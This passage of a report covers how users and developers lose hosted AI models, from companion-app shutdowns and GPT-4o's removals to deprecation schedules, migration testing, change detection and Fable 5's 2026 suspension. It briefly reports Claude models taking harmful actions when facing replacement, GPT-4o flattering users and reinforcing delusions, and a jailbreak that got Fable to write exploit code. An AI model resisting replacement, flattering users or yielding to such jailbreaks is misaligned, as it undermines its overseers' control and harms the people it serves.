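A toy can also lose its model when the model's supplier cuts off the toymaker. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, used OpenAI's GPT-4o model by default. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear had told testers how to light matches and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. According to *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (Veltman, 2025), OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for violating its rules on protecting minors. Parents who owned the bear had no say, because OpenAI's customer was FoloToy.

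FoloToy paused sales, spent a week on a safety review and resumed sales the same month. It is unclear which model the bear used next. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that FoloToy's website listed OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models among the choices. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that the bear used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance. According to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, OpenAI told PIRG in March 2026 that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1.

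Neither Landymore nor AFP reported that bears already sold had stopped working. FoloToy says in *Building AI Toys for Families* that its toys do not rely on a single model provider by default, which would explain its quick recovery. A toymaker that can switch suppliers is less likely to leave customers with toys that no longer work. But parents may not know which model their child is talking to, and a new one is not necessarily safer. In PIRG's original tests, Kumma also gave dangerous answers when it used a model from another company, Mistral.

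### Replika and Soulmate

Users of companion apps had lost AI companions before these devices failed. In February 2023 the app Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users could still talk to their companions, but some described them as "cold", "hollow" or "lobotomized". Do and colleagues summarise a study by Freitas and colleagues, which found that users could feel their companion had become someone else, mourn it and suffer worse mental health.

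Later that year the companion app Soulmate closed after about a week's notice. The researcher Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the shutdown. Many described the shutdown as a death, literally or metaphorically, and tried to recreate their companion on another service. Moving a companion made sense only to users who thought of it as an idea or a set of data, rather than as something that existed only inside the app.

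### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. It was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period and that old conversations opened in the new model.

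Users protested, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

The second removal came six months later. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users got 15 days' notice, compared with about six weeks for owners of old Kindles. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April. Programmers could still reach a version of it through the API.

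OpenAI said that its newer models now had the warmth and creative ability that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Press reports estimated this at 800,000 people, but OpenAI's announcement gave only the percentage. Willison put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, and 0.1% of that would be 700,000. The percentage may also understate how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it, because OpenAI may have counted users on the free plan, who had not been offered the model since August.

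### Studies of what users went through

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

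Lai also found that posts about losing the choice of model were more likely to demand rights or a say in the decision (28%, versus 15% of other posts), but not clearly more likely to express grief. This suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by keeping GPT-4o available for a while, even if it planned to remove the model eventually. However, the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users.

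Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, covering both removals, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort them. About 23,000 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, and some gave two:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
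| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical value | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history | 11% |

Only about 2% of the posts that could be sorted were mainly about switching to something else, possibly because people who had already switched had less reason to post.

Do and colleagues looked for signs of distress across many companion services. They listed 30 changes or closures on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, and had enough data to analyse 19 of these events. For each one, they collected Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after, about 7.1 million in total. They used software to estimate the share of each day's messages that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a word list to measure the emotional tone of grief.

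The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without the change. It accounted for each community's earlier trend and for posts in three other forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a change, and language associated with grief became more intense. Several of these effects were worse when users lost a way of relating to their companion, or when the company gave them no practical help.

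This is the broadest evidence that ending a companion service can hurt people, but it does not show how many people became ill. The daily share of distressed messages would also rise if upset users posted more and contented users stayed away. The software could misclassify a complaint that a chatbot had been "killed" as something more serious. Unless a change closed the service or cut off all access, the researchers included it only if it had already provoked a documented negative reaction, so the results probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary update.

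### Is attachment a reason to keep a model?

Many of the protesters thought their attachment was a good reason to keep GPT-4o. Some said it had helped them through anxiety or depression, and others had spent months learning to work with it. They were also paying for the service and wanted to choose which model they used. OpenAI accepted part of this argument when it brought GPT-4o back, saying that some users needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth.

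The opposing view is that people became attached to GPT-4o because it told them what they wanted to hear, and that their protests are a reason to retire it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. A member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

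There is evidence for this concern. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company later admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Landymore mentions several lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o contributed to users' deaths by reinforcing their delusions and suicidal thoughts.

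Neither side's evidence settles the matter. Users are sincere when they say they were helped, but people can be wrong about what is good for them, and neither Lai nor Wu measured whether users' health improved. The April update was online only for days, so it is weak evidence about the model people used the rest of the time, and the claims in the lawsuits are allegations. Attachment alone doesn't prove that a model is harmful, because people also become attached to good teachers and doctors. A better study would track users' health, sleep and friendships before and after they changed models.

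When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, its announcement cited low use and better replacements, not safety. The company had also offered the model to paying users for six months after admitting the problem with dependency, which is hard to justify if it thought GPT-4o was too dangerous to keep.

From September 2025 OpenAI tried a middle course, in which ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. This may have protected some people, but others complained that it interrupted them when they most wanted the model they knew.

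Even if GPT-4o was harmful, that would not justify removing it overnight. Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who pointed out that people who already rely on a model for advice about their lives may be hurt when it suddenly disappears. The users most at risk of dependency probably also have the greatest need for the model to be retired gradually.

### How to end a companion considerately

Most companies have done little to prepare their users. In 20 of the 30 events that Do and colleagues listed, the company did not give users adequate information beforehand, and in 22 it offered no practical help such as a refund, a way to save conversations or a farewell.

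Users first need a definite date. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, also summarised by Do and colleagues, people who were warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss than those whose interaction stopped suddenly, and the difference was greatest among the most attached. The experiment does not show how long the warning should be, but families need enough time to find a replacement and prepare a child. Embodied first told Moxie's owners to expect only days before the servers closed. It later set 30 January as the latest closing date, but in December families did not know they might have those extra weeks, so they could not plan for them.

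During the notice period, users should be able to download their conversations, any memories the service has stored about them, and the instructions that define the companion's character. Inflection, the company behind the chatbot Pi, provided a tool for exporting conversations when it shifted its focus to business customers. A user who has all three can try to recreate the companion with another model. The new version will not be quite the same, and someone who feels that Rui cannot exist without GPT-4o may not want to try, but they would still have the conversations to read.

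Children need an explanation from an adult before the companion stops responding. Embodied did well to give parents a letter to help with this. A good explanation would be truthful and simple: the company ran out of money, the robot will stop talking, and the child did nothing wrong. The robot should not act out an illness or death. One participant in Yang and colleagues' survey was appalled that Moxie seemed "coded to more or less simulate death".

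Avoiding false hope is also important. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied posts about endings in five Reddit communities and found that people who thought a change might be reversible could get stuck trying to fix their companion. Those who chose to end the relationship themselves showed more signs of closure. Embodied told families that it was still looking for a new "home" for Moxie, which was honest, but a child could easily have taken it as a promise that the robot would come back.

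Finally, companies should keep the old and new versions available together for a while. Paying ChatGPT users had six months to compare GPT-4o with its successors, although only because OpenAI had reversed its first decision. Companies can also reduce use gradually. When Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, decided in October 2025 to stop open-ended chats for users under 18, it first limited them to two hours a day and ended access by late November. Some still found the loss very distressing. An overlap costs money, and it is wrong when the product is an immediate danger, as was Kumma, a toy bear that could tell children where to find knives.

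Researchers disagree about what should happen after the overlap. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry that holding on to a companion can keep people dependent, and would prefer a clear ending that directs them towards other people. Adults can reasonably choose between these approaches, so a company should offer both a proper farewell and a copy of the data. A provider can also store a retired model's parameters in case it wants to bring the model back, but this does not help users in the meantime.

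As with other connected products, a company has to make arrangements for a shutdown before it runs out of money. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests insurance to keep the necessary servers running, or a contractual duty to release the code. Embodied released its home server and its letter for children only after its funding had collapsed.

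## Replacing a hosted AI model that is retired or changed

A company that builds software on a hosted AI model usually gets more warning than ChatGPT's users got before they lost GPT-4o. The provider publishes a deprecation notice saying that it will remove the model and gives a retirement date, after which requests normally fail. The customer has until then to find a replacement and adapt the software to it. A provider can also change the model behind an existing name, and the customer may not know that anything needs adapting.

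### What the providers promise

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, according to its *Deprecations* page. It promises at least three months for specialised variants, such as those for programming, but may retire a preview model with only two weeks' notice. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives at least 60 days' notice for every publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations* page.

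Anthropic also publishes the earliest date on which it might retire each current model. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027. The published date is the nearest equivalent to a connected device's support period, because a customer can read it before building anything. A year is short, but Anthropic may keep a model longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest retirement date in October 2026 and was still in service in early December.

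Google promises at least two weeks' notice before it withdraws a preview version of its Gemini models. On 26 February 2026, however, it announced in its release notes that Gemini 3 Pro Preview would shut down on 9 March, only 11 days later, though it may have emailed customers sooner. Google says in its naming guide that stable models "usually don't change", but the guide sets no minimum notice for them.

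Requests to a retired Claude model return an error. Google often routes requests for its own retired models to newer ones instead. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 at an introductory price that was to last until the end of December, so customers could reasonably have expected the model to last that long too. On 8 October it began sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the release notes contain no earlier warning. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, records two more cases in December. Google started routing requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash on 1 December. The same day, it announced that it would replace Gemini 4 Argon, then seven weeks old, on 15 December.

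Routing requests from a retired model to a new one keeps a customer's software running. That is better than returning an error for a chatbot that recommends films, but worse for software that sorts insurance claims, because the new model may sort them differently before anyone has tested it. The customer also starts paying the new model's price.

Google's business platform, Google Cloud, follows a different timetable. On 16 November, its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed 3.7 Flash among the models customers could use for discounted, delayed requests.

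### How long models last

Readers can use the providers' tables to calculate how long a model was available. The date in a model's name is only a rough guide to its launch. The name of Claude Opus 3 contains 29 February 2024, but Anthropic released it in March. For the Gemini models below, the end date is the day Google starts sending requests to another model.

| Model | Available from | End date | Lifetime | Notice |
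|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first snapshot | May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5, first snapshot | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months | 189 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
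| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 months | 29 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks | None in the release notes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 9 weeks | 14 days |

None of these comes close to the five years of support that California's Senate voted to require for connected devices. Sonnet 4.5 lasted less than a quarter of that. If each model lasted 14 to 16 months, software with a five-year life would need three or four replacements, even if the company adopted every model on its launch day. Companies that adopt a model later get much less time with it. A customer who chose Sonnet 4.5 on its first anniversary would have received the deprecation notice the next day and had two months of use.

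The comparison is a little unfair to the AI companies, because an API customer has no hardware to discard. But the customer still has to pay for the work of moving to another model, and has to do it again a year or so later.

A provider's assurance that it will keep serving a model may not last long. On 18 September 2026, Google told existing users of its Gemini 2.5 models that it would keep serving them "until further notice". It gave that notice for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash 45 days later.

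### Moving to a replacement

The customer first has to find every place where its software uses the old model. Anthropic lets customers download a spreadsheet of their usage, broken down by model and API key. The customer should also search its own code and ask its suppliers whether their products rely on the same model.

A customer then has to find the right retirement date, because the same model can retire at different times on different platforms. Patel (2026) asked about this in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, a post on a forum run by Microsoft, whose Azure cloud sells access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to the accepted answer, the model's early snapshots would stop working on 31 March for standard Azure deployments and on 1 October for other types. OpenAI's own API was due to keep the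 first snapshot until 23 October.

The customer should make sure the software calls a snapshot, which is a fixed version of the model, rather than a name that the provider can point to a different model. Google's name "gemini-flash-latest" pointed to Gemini 3 Flash Preview from January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash from May. A customer using that name to measure the old model's performance could have tested two different models without realising it.

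The test set should consist of real requests, including rare and difficult ones, with a clear rule for what counts as a good answer. The customer has to collect the old model's answers before the retirement date, because it can't produce more afterwards. Storing the tests outside the provider's systems is safer. OpenAI's service for running such tests, Evals, was scheduled to close on 30 November 2026, 11 days before the end of GPT-5's first snapshot. OpenAI had announced that snapshot's retirement in June, and existing tests were due to become read-only on 31 October, so customers had more than four months to test replacements in Evals. They had to transfer the tests elsewhere to reuse them for a later model change.

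A replacement model should have plenty of time left before its own retirement. In November 2025, OpenAI recommended a chat version of GPT-5.1 to developers using a version of GPT-4o that was due to shut down in February 2026. OpenAI shut down the replacement that July. Google told users of a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to move to another preview on 31 March 2026, then shut down the second preview on 25 May.

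A new model may also reject requests that worked with the old one. Many programs set a low "temperature", a number that controls how randomly the model chooses words, to get consistent answers. Anthropic's October 2026 API version returns an error if a request contains this setting. Google's models since Gemini 3.6 Flash ignore it, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. This is harder to notice than an error. These Google models also reject requests in which the developer has written the opening words of the model's answer, a common way of controlling the answer's format.

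Once the requests work, the customer runs the test set on both models and revises the instructions (the prompt) where the new one does worse. *Gemini migration guide*, a post on Google Cloud's forum, also recommends a load test to check that the new model can handle the expected number of requests. A model with better scores on public tests can still fail at a customer's task. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer reports that only the preview of 2.5 Flash-Lite could do one simple task reliably, that Gemini 3 Flash made things up 90% of the time on that task, and that Gemini 3.1 was too expensive. This is one person's account, and the preview label was a warning, but a test set should reveal this kind of problem before the old model is retired.

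The last step before switching is to run both models on live requests for a week or two while users see only the old model's answers. This doubles the bill during that time, but it catches types of request that the test set missed. The customer can then move a small share of users to the new model and increase it gradually. The customer can return to the old model only until its retirement date, so a company with 60 days' notice should aim to switch well before day 60.

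For customers who no longer have time for the full procedure, Google Cloud suggests changing the model name, testing the most important functions and deploying the result.

### How many test questions are enough

Suppose the old model answers 90% of questions correctly and the new one 85%. This is a serious decline, since wrong answers rise by half, but a small test can easily miss it. If each model gets its own random sample of questions, the number needed for each is approximately:

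n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

The 0.05 is the difference between the two accuracy rates. The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.05. The second bracket measures how much the scores vary by chance.

With only 100 questions per model, the test would detect the decline about one time in five. Detecting a smaller decline, from 90% to 88%, would take about 3,800 questions per model.

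The test needs fewer questions if both models answer the same ones, because only the questions on which they differ help show which is better. If the old model alone is right on 7% of questions and the new one alone on 2%, the difference is still five points, but about 280 questions are enough to detect it. If the models disagree more often, the customer needs more questions.

At the standard price of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in December 2026, sending 680 questions to each of two models would cost only about $19, assuming 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output per question. Checking the 1,360 answers by hand would take almost 23 hours at a minute each. Tasks with a single correct answer, such as extracting a date from an invoice, are therefore much easier to test than tasks such as writing a sympathetic letter.

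### What a customer cannot move

Some customers have paid a provider to fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples. The provider keeps the resulting parameters, which work only with the original base model. When OpenAI retires a base model, its fine-tuned versions stop working too.

A customer that kept its training examples can normally use them to train a new model. But OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing ones can't train new models after 6 January 2027. A customer whose fine-tuned model is retired after that will have to write a detailed prompt for an ordinary OpenAI model or train a model elsewhere.

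Google still offers fine-tuning, but customers may lose the ability to combine it with batch processing. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer described using a fine-tuned model to process requests in large batches. According to Google's documentation, fine-tuned versions of its newer models did not support this. The documentation also gave conflicting retirement dates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google Cloud opened fine-tuning for the successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, on 19 October 2026, one day before the earlier of those dates, but its announcement did not mention batch processing.

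A recommended replacement can also be unavailable in the region where a customer's data must stay. The maker of a family wellness app explained in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* that its Canadian users' data had to stay in Canada. Google had announced that 2.5 Flash would enter a new support stage on 20 October, but the recommended replacements ran only in the United States, the European Union or an unspecified "global" location. On 9 November, about three weeks after the change was due, Google Cloud added a Canadian location for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave the app's maker a suitable replacement.

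OpenAI's table of recommended replacements lists none for Sora 2, its video-generation model. OpenAI told developers on 24 March 2026 that it would remove the model and the API built for it on 24 September, less than a year after the date of the first snapshot. Six months was enough time to switch to a competitor's video model, but an app maker would have had to rewrite its requests and accept videos that looked different. Someone halfway through a series of films would probably have noticed the change of style more than a programmer notices a change of chatbot.

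### Silent changes

A hosted model's behavior can also change without notice while its name stays the same. 9to5Google (2025) reported that Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025 without notifying users in the app. A provider may change the model's parameters, add hidden instructions, or save money by storing the parameters less precisely (quantization). New chips or software can also alter the answers slightly.

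Some changes to hosted large language models (LLMs) are mistakes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that worsened Claude's answers. At their peak the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went undetected for weeks. The paper also mentions three incidents that year in which rogue employees or a bad update altered the instructions given to the chatbot Grok on the social network X. A fixed snapshot protects a customer from planned upgrades but not from errors like these.

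Lingjiao Chen and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023, when they found that ChatGPT's performance on some tasks had changed within months. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the results are of historical interest. Newer studies have focused on detecting changes cheaply enough to check for them continuously.

### Detecting a change

To choose each token, a language model first calculates a probability for every token it could produce. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these numbers. The numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because the provider processes many customers' requests together. The researchers therefore repeat the request,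 calculate the average for each token, and compare the averages from two periods:

S = the mean, over all tokens, of |average in period 1 − average in period 2|

To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, a computer pools the readings from both periods, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S each time. If, for example, fewer than 5% of the random splits give an S as large as the original S, the model has probably changed.

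The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models. It ranked a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a set of algebra questions and 67% for an earlier method that compares whole answers. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the earlier method. The five models had at most eight billion parameters, so the results may differ for the largest commercial models.

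They then checked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Among six of the ten providers, the rate ranged from 0.8 to 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year. The changes are only suspected because an outsider cannot see what the provider did. Some may have had no noticeable effect on the answers.

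Of the 37 changes, 34 involved open-weight models. A customer who rents an open-weight model from a host therefore has no guarantee that the host's software or settings will stay the same. This is not evidence that closed models are more stable, because most of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host open-weight models.

This method's main drawback is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, return the probabilities it needs. The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's ordinary output. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the answer.

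Temperature explains why these prompts are so sensitive. If the model's score for one token exceeds its score for another by d, and the temperature is T, the first token's share of their combined probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/T)). When the scores are equal, each token's share is 50%. If an update then raises one score by 0.01, that token's share barely changes at a temperature of 1 but rises to more than 99.99% at a temperature of 0.001, so a few repeated requests at the lower temperature reveal the update.

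To find border inputs, the researchers send each random prompt three times at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. For most of the commercial APIs they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They tried the method on 131 endpoints and reported that it costs a thirtieth as much as comparable methods. Newer models may be harder to monitor this way, because Anthropic and Google no longer let customers set a low temperature on them.

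A third system, presented in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), compares whole answers. It regularly sends an endpoint the same prompts and tests whether the distribution of answers has shifted. In controlled trials, it detected changes of model, version, quantization and the software running the model. When the researchers monitored one model at several hosts, its stability differed substantially between hosts and over time at the same host. Ordinary measures of reliability would miss such changes, since a server can respond quickly and never fail while its answers change.

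Customers can't use any of these methods to tell whether the answers have become worse. It makes sense to run a cheap check every hour or day and repeat the full test set whenever the check detects a change. A small company that can't do this could at least rerun 50 important requests each week and have someone read the answers. Fifty requests are too few to detect a five-point decline, but should be enough to show that a model has started answering in the wrong format.

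### Research that nobody can repeat

Scientists repeat each other's experiments to find mistakes, but they can repeat one that used a hosted model only while the provider keeps the model available. OpenAI shut down its March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 in March 2026 and scheduled the June 2023 snapshot to close that October, so nobody outside the company can rerun the 2023 ChatGPT study's comparison of the two.

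Retirement also prevents new research on old models. Someone who invents a better test of honesty in 2027 may want to know whether models have become more honest since 2024, but can test only the models that still run. Anthropic lists the loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the disadvantages of retiring models.

Researchers can reduce the damage by publishing every prompt and answer and naming the exact model snapshot and settings. Others can then check how the answers were scored, though they can't ask the retired model new questions. Using an open-weight model and storing a copy of it solves more of the problem, but only for questions that an open-weight model can answer, which excludes questions about how Claude behaves.

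### Preserving a model's parameters

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the parameters of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives four reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when faced with replacement and given no other way to object. Anthropic also thinks it possible, though very uncertain, that a model has interests of its own. It therefore interviews each model before retirement and stores the answers, without promising to act on them.

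Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of its chatbot can still choose the model, and developers can apply for API access. Anthropic intends to approve applications liberally, which should help researchers. It also began publishing weekly essays by Opus 3 after the model expressed an interest, during the interview, in sharing its reflections. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many people were fond of it and it was interesting to study, and has not promised to do the same for other models.

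For most retired models, the parameters still exist but customers cannot use them. Storing parameters is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. But to run the model at a useful speed, the provider has to load all the parameters into the memory of specialised chips. A single copy would need at least 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and they would have to stay ready day and night even if only a few people used the model. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

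OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated computing capacity to developers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown date. This could make sense for a bank that has spent a year getting a system approved, but probably not for a graduate student.

Customers can't move these models to another company, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes their parameters. In July 2026, Google Cloud gave three months' notice that it would stop serving 16 open-weight models, including versions of DeepSeek and Llama. Its customers could look for another host, whereas users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to change models.

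Anthropic's promise also lasts only as long as the company does, a limit that Insteon's customers will recognize. It does not specify who would receive the parameters if Anthropic failed.

Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, finds the case for preservation considerable but objects to an unconditional promise. Researchers might discover, months after a model's release, that it can help someone build a biological weapon. If its parameters were kept, someone might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. Haggstrom also rejects preserving models to discourage them from behaving harmfully when they face replacement, arguing that a company should never have deployed a model it has to placate. A reader of the essay suggested keeping a dangerous model offline for study and deleting it after a fixed time. Such an exception would barely affect ordinary users, since they could not have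 used the stored model anyway.

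## Preparing for sudden loss of a hosted AI model

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, which gives customers time to find and test a replacement. But on 12 June 2026 it disabled its newest model, Claude Fable 5, without notice to customers, within hours of receiving a government order. To prepare for a sudden loss like this, customers need a replacement that already works.

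### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday. It used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to bar every foreign national, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned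 both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same weaknesses, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

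Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected users. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own apps and API the next day. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

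The restored service included a new Anthropic filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming than before. When the filter stopped a request, Fable's users saw a notice and Opus 4.8 answered instead. A customer who had tested Fable in its first three days therefore had to test it again in July.

### What customers lost

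The best-documented complaint came from Legion, a Californian company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion sued the US government on 23 June. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion said in its filing that it had instantly lost "the latest tool at the centre of its development" and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential".

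The Next Web (2026) wrote that the Canadian team lost its ability to do its job when Fable was suspended. That is hard to believe, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models. Legion's competitors had lost Fable too, so none of them could use it to gain an advantage. Legion argued more convincingly that it could not plan its work, since nobody knew on 23 June whether the suspension would last another week or another year.

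British companies that had started building Fable into their systems probably had to go back to earlier models, according to *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026). Its main source is the head of Civo, a London cloud company that would gain if British firms left its American rivals. The source described what may have happened rather than particular losses.

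The documented damage was small mainly because Fable was new. A company that had spent a year adapting its prompts and software to the model would have lost far more in the same 18 days. This possibility worried European executives. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall (*This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*, 2026) that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea that the United States could cut off access. Nolan (*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026) described the order as the first real use of what some had called a "kill switch".

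### Is using a hosted model an export?

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department fairly often sends such letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. A letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

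The Commerce Department cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in a 2018 law, allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second allows controls on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, which makes it a poor basis for excluding Canadians.

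Both provisions also require an export. Someone who uses Fable sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's parameters or code. Mayer Brown points out that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

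The government's best reply is that a foreign company could train a copy of the model on its answers to a huge number of questions, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its compiled version. A skilled programmer can sometimes do that, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled version as an export. If that risk does not make sharing a compiled program an export, the risk of distillation probably does not make access to a model one either.

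Legion made a similar argument in court, and it looks like a good one, but a customer can't rely on winning in time. Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening. Legion took 11 days to file its suit, and the government lifted the controls a week after that.

### Other ways to lose a model suddenly

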